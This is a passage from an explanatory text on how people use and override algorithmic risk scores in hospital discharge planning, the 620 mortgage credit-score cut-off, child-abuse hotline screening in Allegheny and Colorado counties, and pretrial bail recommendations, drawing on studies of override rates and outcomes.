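Some hospitals use discharge predictions to find out why the model and the physician disagree. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that Hartford HealthCare, which runs seven hospitals in Connecticut, developed with researchers at MIT. Each morning, the tool uses the latest measurements, laboratory results and other records to estimate every patient's chance of leaving within 24 and 48 hours. Staff can see which facts raised or lowered the estimate. A patient who gets worse overnight therefore has a new prediction by morning, whereas naviHealth's staff run nH Predict in the hospital and again when the patient arrives at the nursing home.

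Doctors at Hartford also make their own predictions. Na and colleagues found that combining these with the model's 48-hour predictions could allow 10% to 28.7% more discharges, with fewer patients returning to hospital within 7 or 30 days. This suggests that the doctors' predictions and the model's each contained information that the other lacked.

*Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) describes how the hospitals handle disagreements between the physician and the model. The care team discusses each patient, and the physician sets an expected discharge date. If the model's prediction differs, the team looks for an obstacle it can remove. The physician may know of a complication that the prediction doesn't account for, or the prediction may help the team notice a patient who is only waiting for someone to arrange home care.

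The results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the prediction. Na and colleagues report that the average stay fell by 0.67 days per patient after the hospitals adopted the tool. Siwicki gives a later figure of around 5% relative to the period before the tool. Hartford also standardised its daily team meetings and assigned more physicians to particular units during that time, and a Hartford executive credits the combination of these changes and the tool. Hartford has a commercial interest as well, because it created a company with one of the MIT researchers to build the tool, and Na and colleagues expect the shorter stays to be worth $55 million to $72 million a year. Neither source reports how often physicians kept their own discharge date when it differed from the model's, or how those patients fared.

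## The 620 credit score in American mortgage lending

American mortgage lenders sell most of the loans they make. The biggest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which Congress created to keep money flowing into home loans. They bear much of the loss if borrowers stop paying, so they set conditions for the loans they buy. In 1995 both companies told lenders to look more closely at applicants with a credit score below 620. Over the next two decades, 620 became a minimum.

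The FICO score, designed by the Fair Isaac company, ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment, or do worse, in the next two years. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and higher scores mean lower risk. The score reflects a person's record of borrowing and repaying but not their income or savings, so a lender who examines an application closely often has relevant information that the score leaves out.

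### From a closer look to a minimum

*Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman 2014) argues that the cut-off began as an instruction to lenders about how carefully to check applicants. An earlier version of the paper quotes the original letters. Freddie Mac's letter of July 1995 set up three tiers. For scores above 660, lenders were to do a "basic" review of the applicant's credit history, and for scores between 620 and 660 a "comprehensive" one. Below 620, they were to be "cautious" and "perform a particularly detailed review of all aspects of the borrower's credit history". Unless there were extenuating circumstances, they were to treat such a score as "a strong indication that the borrower does not show sufficient willingness to repay".

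Below 620, then, refusal was presumptive from the start. But the lender decided what counted as an extenuating circumstance.

Fannie Mae sent its own letter later that year. Its research had found that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small group but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. According to American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*, Fannie Mae promised not to challenge lenders over loans based on scores alone during a transition period. The newspaper concluded that lenders would be wise to adopt scoring anyway, since Freddie Mac was already using scores in its quality checks.

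Neither company called 620 a minimum. In its 1997 guidance, Fannie Mae told underwriters, the staff who decide on loan applications, to use good judgement and consider each applicant's circumstances. It added, "We do not specify a minimum FICO Bureau Score". In 1998 Fannie Mae staff wrote that both companies had repeatedly told lenders this, which suggests that many lenders were treating 620 as a minimum.

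Lenders had reason to turn away applicants with scores below 620, since doing so lost them only the profit on one loan. Approving someone with a score of 610 meant paying for the most detailed review. American Banker's *Agencies* reported that Freddie Mac had also announced it would examine more of the high-risk loans itself. If a loan broke the guidelines, the buyer could make the lender take it back, and a lender that kept breaking them could lose Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac as a customer.

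Software then made the cut-off part of the routine. In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae introduced Desktop Underwriter, programs that took an applicant's details and quickly returned a recommendation. "Accept" or "approve" was usually final. The programs never recommended rejection, but after a "caution" or "refer" a person might take over, gather more evidence about income and savings, ask about recent missed payments and perhaps interview the applicant.

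Both programs calculated risk as a smooth function of the score, but Freddie Mac executives told Bubb and Kaufman that additional rules overrode the result for certain groups, including everyone below 620. This created a cutoff at 620, like the one at 18 in Allegheny County's hotline tool. An applicant with 619 was noticeably less likely to get an "approve" than a similar applicant with 620.

Lenders also used the programs for loans they meant to keep or sell to other investors, so the cut-off spread well beyond Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Advantage Mortgage, which lent to riskier borrowers, required a second review of every loan with a credit score below 620, however strong the rest of the application was.

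Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter had no formal minimum score until 2008, and even after that the company allowed exceptions for some manually underwritten loans. Freddie Mac's *5202.4* (2016), a section of its guide for lenders, requires borrowers with a usable score to have at least 620. By then the cut-off was close to binding for a loan officer who wanted to sell an ordinary loan to either company.

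### Finding the rule in the data

Someone with a score of 619 is almost exactly as likely to default as someone with 620, and about as many people have one score as the other. If lenders responded only to risk, the number of mortgages would change little from one score to the next, so a large jump at 620 must come from a rule.

Economists measure such a jump with a method called regression discontinuity. They count the loans at every score, fit one smooth curve to the counts below 620 and another to those above, and measure the gap between the curves at the cut-off:

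Y = α + βT + f(s) + T × g(s) + ε.

Here Y is the number of loans at a given score, and s is that score minus 620. T is 1 for scores of 620 or more and 0 for lower ones. The curves f and g both equal zero at the cut-off, β is the size of the jump in Y there, and ε is the remaining variation. If Y is instead the default rate, β measures any jump in defaults.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers at higher cost. A 2008 version of the paper covers more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold to private investors. The number of "low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income, was on average about 110% higher just above 620 than just below. Keys and colleagues also looked for jumps at every other possible score, and the one at 620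 was an extreme outlier.

Borrowers just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often than those just below, although their higher scores should have meant very slightly fewer defaults. The average default rate was about 5%, so the difference was 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Interest rates and the size of the loan relative to the house price did not change at 620, so the likely explanation is that lenders checked borrowers above the cut-off less carefully. Among borrowers who had documented their income and assets, the number of loans doubled at a different cut-off, 600, but defaults did not rise there, so a lender's extra checks seem to matter most when the loan file contains little evidence.

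### Why lenders checked less above 620

Keys and colleagues blame securitization, in which lenders sell loans that others bundle into investments. They argue that investors preferred loans to borrowers who scored above 620, so lenders could sell those loans more easily and had less reason to investigate the borrowers. Bubb and Kaufman reply that lenders were following Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's instructions about which borrowers to check closely.

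Bubb and Kaufman also explain why a sensible lender might want such a cut-off. Suppose a share x of applicants with a given score would repay, and the lender loses the whole loan if a borrower defaults. A closer check costs c for each dollar of the loan and exposes a future defaulter with probability d. On average it saves (1 − x)d, so it is worth doing when

(1 − x)d > c, or x < 1 − c/d.

If a check costs 1% of the loan and catches one future defaulter in five, it saves the lender money only when the risk of default is above 5%. Default risk changes gradually with credit score, but the lender either does the check or skips it, so its behaviour changes abruptly at the score where the risk crosses 5%.

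The two explanations differ in what they predict about the share of loans that lenders sell. If easier selling caused the lax checks, that share should jump at 620. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only sold loans, so it couldn't show whether the share jumped. Bubb and Kaufman's records also included loans that lenders had kept. The table gives their estimates for loans from 2003 to 2007. "Jumbo" loans are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and default means falling at least 61 days behind within three years.

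| Loans and cut-off | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary size, 620 | +3.3 points (from 23.2%) | −0.6 points |
| Ordinary size, 660 | +2.1 points (from 15.3%) | −0.2 points |
| Jumbo, 620 | +3.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Jumbo, 660 | +3.2 points | no significant change |

Defaults jump at both credit scores named in Freddie Mac's letter, while the share of loans sold barely changes. Lenders also kept using the cut-offs in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had stopped buying loans.

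Evidence also supports Keys and colleagues. Georgia and New Jersey briefly had strict laws against predatory lending, which made investors wary of loans from those states. The jump in loans at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned after legislators softened them. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted lending directly, and they find no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig used data that included loans banks had kept, and again concluded that securitization affected checks on low-documentation subprime loans. Easier selling may well have made lenders more careless in that market. But Bubb and Kaufman's account of where the 620 rule came from is more convincing, because it also explains 660 and the jumps in default without a jump in sales.

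On either account, the jump in defaults suggests that human checks had some value. In the jumbo sample, lenders made 1,530 loans at 619 and 3,238 at 620. If equally many people applied at each score, lenders turned away about 1,700 people at 619 whom they would have accepted at 620. For the default rate to be 3.4 points higher at 620, those 1,700 would have had to default about 6.4 points more often than the 1,530 who got loans. Lenders were therefore refusing somewhat riskier borrowers, but if the default rate at 619 was about 23%, as it was for ordinary-sized loans, roughly 70% of the people they refused would have stayed out of default for three years.

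The score's accuracy may also have depended on those checks. In a 2004 internal Freddie Mac email, quoted in testimony on the House Oversight Democrats' website, Donald Bisenius suspected that FICO scores predicted mortgage defaults well partly because lenders traditionally did so much other checking. He warned that the relationship between scores and defaults could change if lenders stopped.

### Low-side and high-side overrides

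Lenders classify overrides by direction. In a low-side override, the lender approves an applicant below the cut-off, such as someone with a score of 605 and large savings. In a high-side override, the lender refuses an applicant above it, such as someone with a score of 700 who has just lost a job. Federal Reserve economists quoted by Bubb and Kaufman expected in 1996 that any cut-off would lead to some overrides of each kind.

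A lender can learn from low-side overrides because it sees whether those borrowers repay, but it can't learn from high-side overrides in the same way because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. As at the hotline, the direction of an override also affects how often it has to be right. If a default costs four times as much as a good loan earns, low-side overrides pay off only if more than 80% of those borrowers repay, while high-side overrides pay off if more than 20% of the people refused would have defaulted.

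Bank supervisors watch override rates partly because a cut-off limits a bank's risk, and low-side overrides approve loans that fall below it. A rising override rate may also mean that staff no longer trust the model, possibly with good reason. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring and Model Development and Maintenance* warns that models lose predictive power unless lenders adjust them as loan performance and the population change.

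Overrides also raise fair lending concerns. Two applicants with the same credit record get the same score, but an underwriter may grant an exception to only one of them. If white applicants with a score of 610 get exceptions more often than otherwise similar Black applicants, the bank may be breaking the law. Supervisors therefore have good reasons to ask about overrides, but their questions also give banks a reason to keep overrides rare, even when they would be accurate.

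### Making overrides easier

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when a lender's staff can override a model more easily. The lenders were 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. Many required a Credit2B report before they approved credit. Some had to follow its recommendation strictly, while others allowed small departures or required a senior manager's approval.

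At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended limit. Staff could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". Moving it changed the report itself, so an override now met the paperwork requirements.

Departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Total lending did not change. Staff made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with higher predicted risk.

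Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more at the suppliers with the slider, and they sent fewer debts to collection agencies. The gains came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, which the model presumably had little data on. The extra discretion made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media.

It made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. That may have been deliberate, because orders grew much more at suppliers with the slider, and a supplier might accept some late payment to win a sale. The model predicted only payment, but the staff also cared about sales.

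Credit2B did not record how staff moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts lent. They did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board. Sutherland (2020) objects that the extra departures mostly concerned newer customers, about whom staff had had less time to learn. Costello and colleagues answer that suppliers investigate new customers closely, and that the model has little payment history for them.

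The evidence on human judgement is less favourable in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was widest at cut-offs where their own interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

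These results can both be right, because the car-loan experiment compared people with an algorithm, while the slider let people adjust one. Incentives probably also matter. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to data, and less when they had conflicts of interest.

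### The end of the 620 minimum

Fannie Mae has dropped the 620 minimum for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter. It announced the change on 24 September 2025 in its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), and the change applies to new loan files created on or after 16 November. Previously, a single borrower's score, or the average score of people borrowing together, had to be at least 620. Freddie Mac made a similar change earlier in 2025, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

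In place of the 620 minimum, Desktop Underwriter, which considers more than a credit score, applies its own minimum standard based on its assessment of how the borrower has handled credit. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) says that the program will use its "comprehensive analysis of risk factors to determine eligibility". Loan officers gained no new power to approve someone whom the program rates as too risky.

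The program had calculated its own risk rating from borrowers' credit reports since 2000, so the 620 minimum was an additional requirement on top of a more detailed model. That helps explain why Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called its removal a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (2025). Lenders must still request a credit score for every borrower, and the 620 minimum still applies in some cases. Pennymac, which buys loans from smaller lenders, keeps it for one of Fannie Mae's refinancing programmes in its notice *25-87* (2025).

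Some applicants with scores below 620 should benefit, because the model can now weigh the rest of their record. An applicant with a score of 612 used to know she was eight points short, but the new standard combines many factors inside the program, so she can no longer tell from her credit score how close she is to meeting it. Economists also can't find the standard by looking for a jump at a particular score.

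## Child-abuse hotlines in Allegheny County and Douglas County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Douglas County, Colorado, both give hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. In Allegheny, a high enough score made investigation the default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. In Douglas, teams of caseworkers saw the score but were free to decide whether to investigate.

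Allegheny's score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, described in the first section. Before the county introduced it in August 2016, staff looked up each family's records in several databases and used their judgement to weigh them. They closed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

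Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller alleges physical or sexual abuse. The tool covers only calls about neglect, truancy, parents' drug use and similar concerns, where the county can choose whether to investigate. These made up 79% of calls in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

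The screener takes the call, enters the details and then sees the score. She recommends what to do, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The supervisor did this on every call, with or without the "mandatory screen-in" label, but the label made screening in the default. A screener who wanted to close a labelled case had to make the effort to persuade the supervisor to depart from that default. But the supervisor's agreement may also have protected the screener, who would then share the blame if the child later came to harm.

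### Decisions before and after the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared screening decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with those from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as its staffing allows. With the tool, they investigated more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of those with low or moderate scores. Among calls with a placement score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

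De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because it came in the month the tool was introduced and they saw no change in county policy at that time. However, the county's evaluation summary lists two policy changes that accompanied the tool. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began to make recommendations. The county also changed its rules on which families must get a preliminary home visit. The tool may therefore not account for the whole rise.

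The investigators who visit families never see the score, so their findings partly check the screeners' choices. The share of investigations that led the county to open a new case for services rose from 18% before the tool to 21% afterwards. The share that investigators connected to a case already open for the family also rose, from 19% to 23%. Screeners were apparently sending investigators to somewhat more of the families who, in the investigators' judgement, needed help.

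### Wrong scores on the screen

Until February 2019, the tool sometimes showed staff the wrong score. Its database queries returned zeros for some facts at the time of the call, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

The fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how hotline staff respond to false scores, which nobody could ethically show them as an experiment. They worked out the correct scores and compared the staff's decisions with both these and the displayed scores.

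| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| True placement score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| True placement score of 18 or more, after the tool | 71% |
| All calls that the tool showed as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls that the tool showed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, compared with 34% of all labels. The 34% includes the mistaken labels, so the override rates for mistaken and correct labels must differ by more than nine points. Staff still followed most of the mistaken labels. Some of the families in those cases probably had a true score of 16 or 17, and staff might have investigated them without any label.

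The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Staff investigated almost 60% of the calls whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the other calls with displayed scores in that range. The investigators' findings supported these choices, because the county offered services after an investigation to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Staff investigated families that truly belonged in the mandatory group about as often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

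Staff had more trouble catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the top range, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families for whom the same scores were correct.

The screeners may not have noticed that the tool's faulty scores were wrong. They did not know about the fault, and they could still open the databases that held the correct facts. A screener who decides mostly from a family's file will agree with the true score more often than with the false one, because the true score summarises the same file. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that staff did pay some attention to the tool. Whether or not they noticed the errors, they avoided much of the automation bias that researchers had seen in cockpit experiments.

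The fault was also easy for people to correct, because the missing facts were in records that screeners already consulted. A model can also have all the right data and still give the wrong prediction, because the case is unusual or the model weights some fact badly. The screener can't correct that kind of error by looking up a record, and needs private information or better judgement instead. The study provides little evidence about how well staff do in those cases.

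De-Arteaga and colleagues also can't establish how many overrides were right, because they measured decisions against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. Someone who closes a case with a corrected score of 19 may have heard a good reason to do so on the phone. If the county doesn't investigate, it may never learn whether the child was in danger. Even a child's later removal from home is an imperfect test, because it depends on what the agency and a judge decide as well as on what happens to the child.

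The study is retrospective, so the researchers could not vary one feature of the hotline at a time. They suspect that access to the original records and experience of working without a score both helped the screeners. The tool also did not explain its scores. An explanation listing "no earlier reports" might have exposed the fault, or it might have led busy staff to think they needn't open the file.

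Screeners corrected for the fault on individual calls, but it persisted until the county fixed it two and a half years after introducing the tool. An organisation that wants to use overrides to find faults in its model probably has to collect the reasons for the overrides and look for patterns.

### Screeners who had only worked with the tool

If staff corrected for the wrong scores because of their earlier experience, that protection could disappear as experienced people leave. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked for signs of this in Allegheny by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 calls before the tool was introduced and 300 after, with 16 junior screeners who started after its introduction. Another 49 people worked as temporary or occasional screeners.

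Senior screeners investigated more families than junior ones at every score, but junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. After allowing for the supervisor, the month and the details of the call, each extra point on the score raised the chance of investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for a senior screener and 1.1 for a junior one. Between scores of 1 and 20, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors.

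Cheng and Chouldechova found no conclusive evidence that experience affected how staff responded to the faulty scores. Both senior and junior screeners compensated for scores that were too low. On calls without the mandatory label, such a score raised the chance of investigation by about 14 percentage points among senior screeners and 15 among junior ones, compared with a correct score of the same size. On labelled calls, supervisors closed somewhat more of the senior screeners' cases when the score was too high, but the difference between the groups was not statistically clear.

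So people who have only worked with a score can still catch some of its errors. But these juniors had been in the job for two years at most when the period with both sets of scores ended. They could read the full records, they had senior colleagues, and supervisors made the final decisions. An office in which nobody had ever screened calls without the tool would be a harder test. It is also possible that supervisors gave the more complicated calls to senior screeners, as some told the researchers they did. (A later section covers measured loss of skill among clinicians who work with AI.)

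### Override rates and later rules in Allegheny

Estimates of how often staff overrode the mandatory label range from about a quarter to 39%. The lowest comes from an early study by Chouldechova and others, which Allegheny County DHS (2024) summarises in a review of research on such tools. The highest is the county's own count for December 2016 to November 2018, when staff agreed with 61% of the automatic recommendations. At either rate, the label was far from binding, and supervisors evidently approved departures from it.

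Allegheny County DHS also describes interviews in which Anna Kawakami and colleagues asked screeners about the tool. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They did not know which facts the model used or how much each one counted, and a few tried to find out by changing a family's details slightly and running the tool again. A screener who needs approval to override the score therefore has to make a case to the supervisor and work out what the model may have missed, and the second task is difficult when nobody has explained the model.

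The county has since changed both the model and the rules. It dropped the prediction of repeat reports and kept only the prediction of removal. It made this change because a high score for repeat reports could reflect problems other than serious abuse or neglect. As of April 2024, the rules worked as follows.

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
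| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Close |
| Any other combination | Any | The score | None |

The software now fills in the default decision, which a supervisor can change, so the score is presumptive at both ends of the scale. Previously it was presumptive only at the top. Allegheny County DHS says that supervisors change the default "regularly" but gives no rate. Without the numeric score, a screener can't tell a family that just reached 18 from one that scored 20.

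The two defaults deserve different treatment if one kind of error is more harmful than the other. In the first section's example, an override that adds an investigation is justified if it is right more than 20% of the time, while one that cancels an investigation has to be right more than 80% of the time. But the county requires a supervisor to approve both, even though much weaker reasons can justify visiting a low-scoring family than closing a high-scoring case. The age limit of 7 reduces this problem by keeping the youngest children out of the low-risk protocol.

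Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 20,000 children from October 2019 to March 2021 with about 31,000 from before the county had any tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, mostly because staff investigated many more families in the high-risk group. Among investigated children, removals from home within 180 days fell by 2.7 points. They also fell by 1.5 points after abuse calls, for which staff did not use the score. The rest of the decline might be due to the tool, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince could not fully separate its effects from those of other policy changes or the pandemic.

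The county plans to give screeners feedback on when their overrides improve or worsen decisions. To do this, it would need to estimate how often the overrides are right, which the published override rates don't measure.

### Free use of the score in Douglas County

Douglas County had no mandatory label. Teams of caseworkers met to review reports, and the county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. Only some of these reports went to teams with access to the score.

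A team first read out the family's history and the new report, which took about seven and a half minutes on average. It then discussed the case and reached an initial view before looking at the score, which it was supposed to take into account in the final decision. The model used 460 facts from past records but nothing from the current report. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

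Caseworkers never questioned a score that agreed with their team's view. When such a score was very high or very low, they noted the agreement and moved on. Scores in the middle frustrated them because they had to choose between investigating and closing the case. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another described middling scores as useless. The screen showed the percentage risk for each score, so a team could have chosen a level of risk that justified a visit, but no team discussed the percentages.

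When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually looked for a reason why the model was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular problems such as alcohol. They also pointed out facts that it lacked, and some of these were good grounds for an override. In four cases, for example, the team closed a report because the family was already in contact with a social worker or somebody had already referred the parents to a substance abuse counsellor. A team also discounted one score because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

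Other explanations were guesses. For instance, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although this model did not use them. Most had little idea how the model worked, and some admitted they had not read the training material. This fits Meehl's worry that people find too many exceptions, and caseworkers who can always think of a flaw in the model will seldom learn from it.

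Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a high score, both from closing the case to acting on it. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse because the evidence was unclear. After seeing a score of 16, one member pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The second report alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open referral. A caseworker was uncomfortable closing it after seeing a score of 20, so the team contacted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a joint investigation. Across the transcripts, scores and final decisions were not significantly associated.

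Allegheny's staff changed many more decisions than Douglas's did, but this doesn't show that a score has an effect only when a rule backs it up, because the counties also differed in other ways. Allegheny's screeners saw the score before they made a recommendation, whereas Douglas teams had already stated a view and may have wanted to defend it. The Douglas recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them.

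The transcripts came from a larger randomised trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman. Eiermann and colleagues report that staff who could see the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, and no less likely to close low-risk ones. This could be because caseworkers fear missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit. According to Allegheny County DHS, the trial also found that the tool reduced the time spent on each report by about 5%, and that staff relied on the score less when they had better information from other sources.

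### Fewer injuries without more investigations

Changes in harm are harder to measure than changes in decisions, but Grimon and Mills (2025) measured both in *Better Together?*, a study of another Colorado county, which Allegheny County DHS identifies as Larimer. Their trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly assigned each household to have a score available or not, and households kept that assignment if they were reported again. Teams of about six social workers could consult the score but did not have to use it. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

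To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They followed 3,431 children from the first year of the trial and counted hospital visits for injuries, starting 30 days after the report. Children without an available score averaged 0.21 visits, and those with one averaged 0.06 fewer, a difference of 29%. An index that combined injuries with four other signs of possible maltreatment was 0.06 standard deviations lower for children with a score. Grimon and Mills chose the first-year sample after registering their plans for the trial, but they report similar results for all the children.

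The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. They investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool, but with it they chose different families within each range of scores. Without the tool, investigators found injuries in 6% of the children they investigated, and with it the rate was about 5 percentage points higher. When teams had the tool, the children whose cases they closed also went on to have somewhat fewer of the hospital visits that suggest harm.

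The teams' notes may help explain the gains. When a score was available, social workers wrote more often about siblings, custody, and how the new allegation related to the family's past. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the history, so the teams could concentrate on facts that it left out. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The notes can't prove this explanation, and a reminder to consider the family's history might have had some of the same effect.

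Counting the decisions in the Douglas transcripts that a team reversed after seeing a score captures only one way a score can help. In the Grimon and Mills trial, someone usually looked up the score after the team had heard the allegation but before it settled on a response, so the score could affect the discussion. A Douglas team that had already reached a view had less opportunity to use the score this way.

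The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Teams in the trial investigated low-scoring Black children and other low-scoring children at similar rates when they had the score, but were far more likely to investigate the Black children when they didn't. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain. Allegheny County DHS cites research that found the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the county's highest-risk calls fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

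### Whether a mandate would have helped

Grimon and Mills used their data to estimate what would happen if the county took away some of the teams' freedom. Without the tool, the children with a score of 20 whose cases the teams closed later did badly, with a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring investigation might have helped them. But when teams could see the score, the corresponding children had far less harm, although the teams closed just as many of their cases. The teams had become better at choosing which high-scoring cases they could safely close. (This last difference was significant only at the 10% level.)

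Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have raised the share of families the county investigated from about 30% to 36%. Grimon and Mills expect that the extra investigations would have reduced harm modestly further. Investigations take staff time and can frighten families, so the requirement doesn't look worthwhile in that county.

They also considered fully binding use, in which the county would investigate only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Because no team worked this way, they had to make assumptions about children whom the teams and the model treated differently. They favoured the model by assuming that families it would have skipped would have done just as well without a visit. Even then, under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, the model alone did no better than the teams with the tool, though the results are too imprecise to establish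 that it did worse. State law would rule out such a system anyway, because it requires the county to investigate some allegations regardless of the score.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* reports evidence more favourable to defaults. Using the method that economists applied to the 620 credit score, it compares children just above a cut-off that makes investigation the default with similar children just below it. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive health care over the following two months. This suggests that some investigations that happen only because of a default protect children, and that overrides cancelling them can harm children.

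The results are compatible because they measure different effects. The study of the cut-off estimates the benefit of visiting families who would not have been visited without the default, while Grimon and Mills estimate what a mandate would add when a team already uses the score well. A county whose staff barely look at the score might gain more from a default than one whose staff use it as the Larimer teams did.

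## Bail and sentencing scores in American courts

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or similar official decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. The judge may accept a promise to return to court or set money bail, which the defendant has to pay or secure before leaving jail. The decision often takes only a few minutes. Nobody has yet proved the charge, so the judge should hold defendants only if they seem too likely to miss court or commit a new crime. Researchers call both pretrial misconduct.

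Many courts give the judge scores for the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss court or commit a new crime. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties use, adds up points for facts about the defendant's age and criminal record. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for each risk, and a warning flag if the risk of violence is high. A second set of rules, which each area adapts to its own policies and resources, turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

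As at the Allegheny hotline, officials choose the cut-off, here for recommending release without bail. New York City's tool recommended it in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. A stricter city could use the same risk estimates but recommend release without bail for half as many people.

RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that most places that have adopted pretrial risk assessments cannot require judges to follow them. Judges often ignore the recommendations, so the tools have done little to reduce money bail or detention. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre 2026), a review of the research, also finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In Kentucky, however, a recommendation changed many decisions even though the score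 behind it stayed the same.

### A new recommendation for an old score

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky scored defendants with a single checklist, giving them up to 24 points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A court pretrial officer described each case to a judge over the phone. The officer could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the score itself.

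In June 2011 a new law kept the checklist and added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls this lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The score now set the default for most defendants, but a judge could easily override it by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

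The law called for lenient bail far more often than judges had been granting it. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

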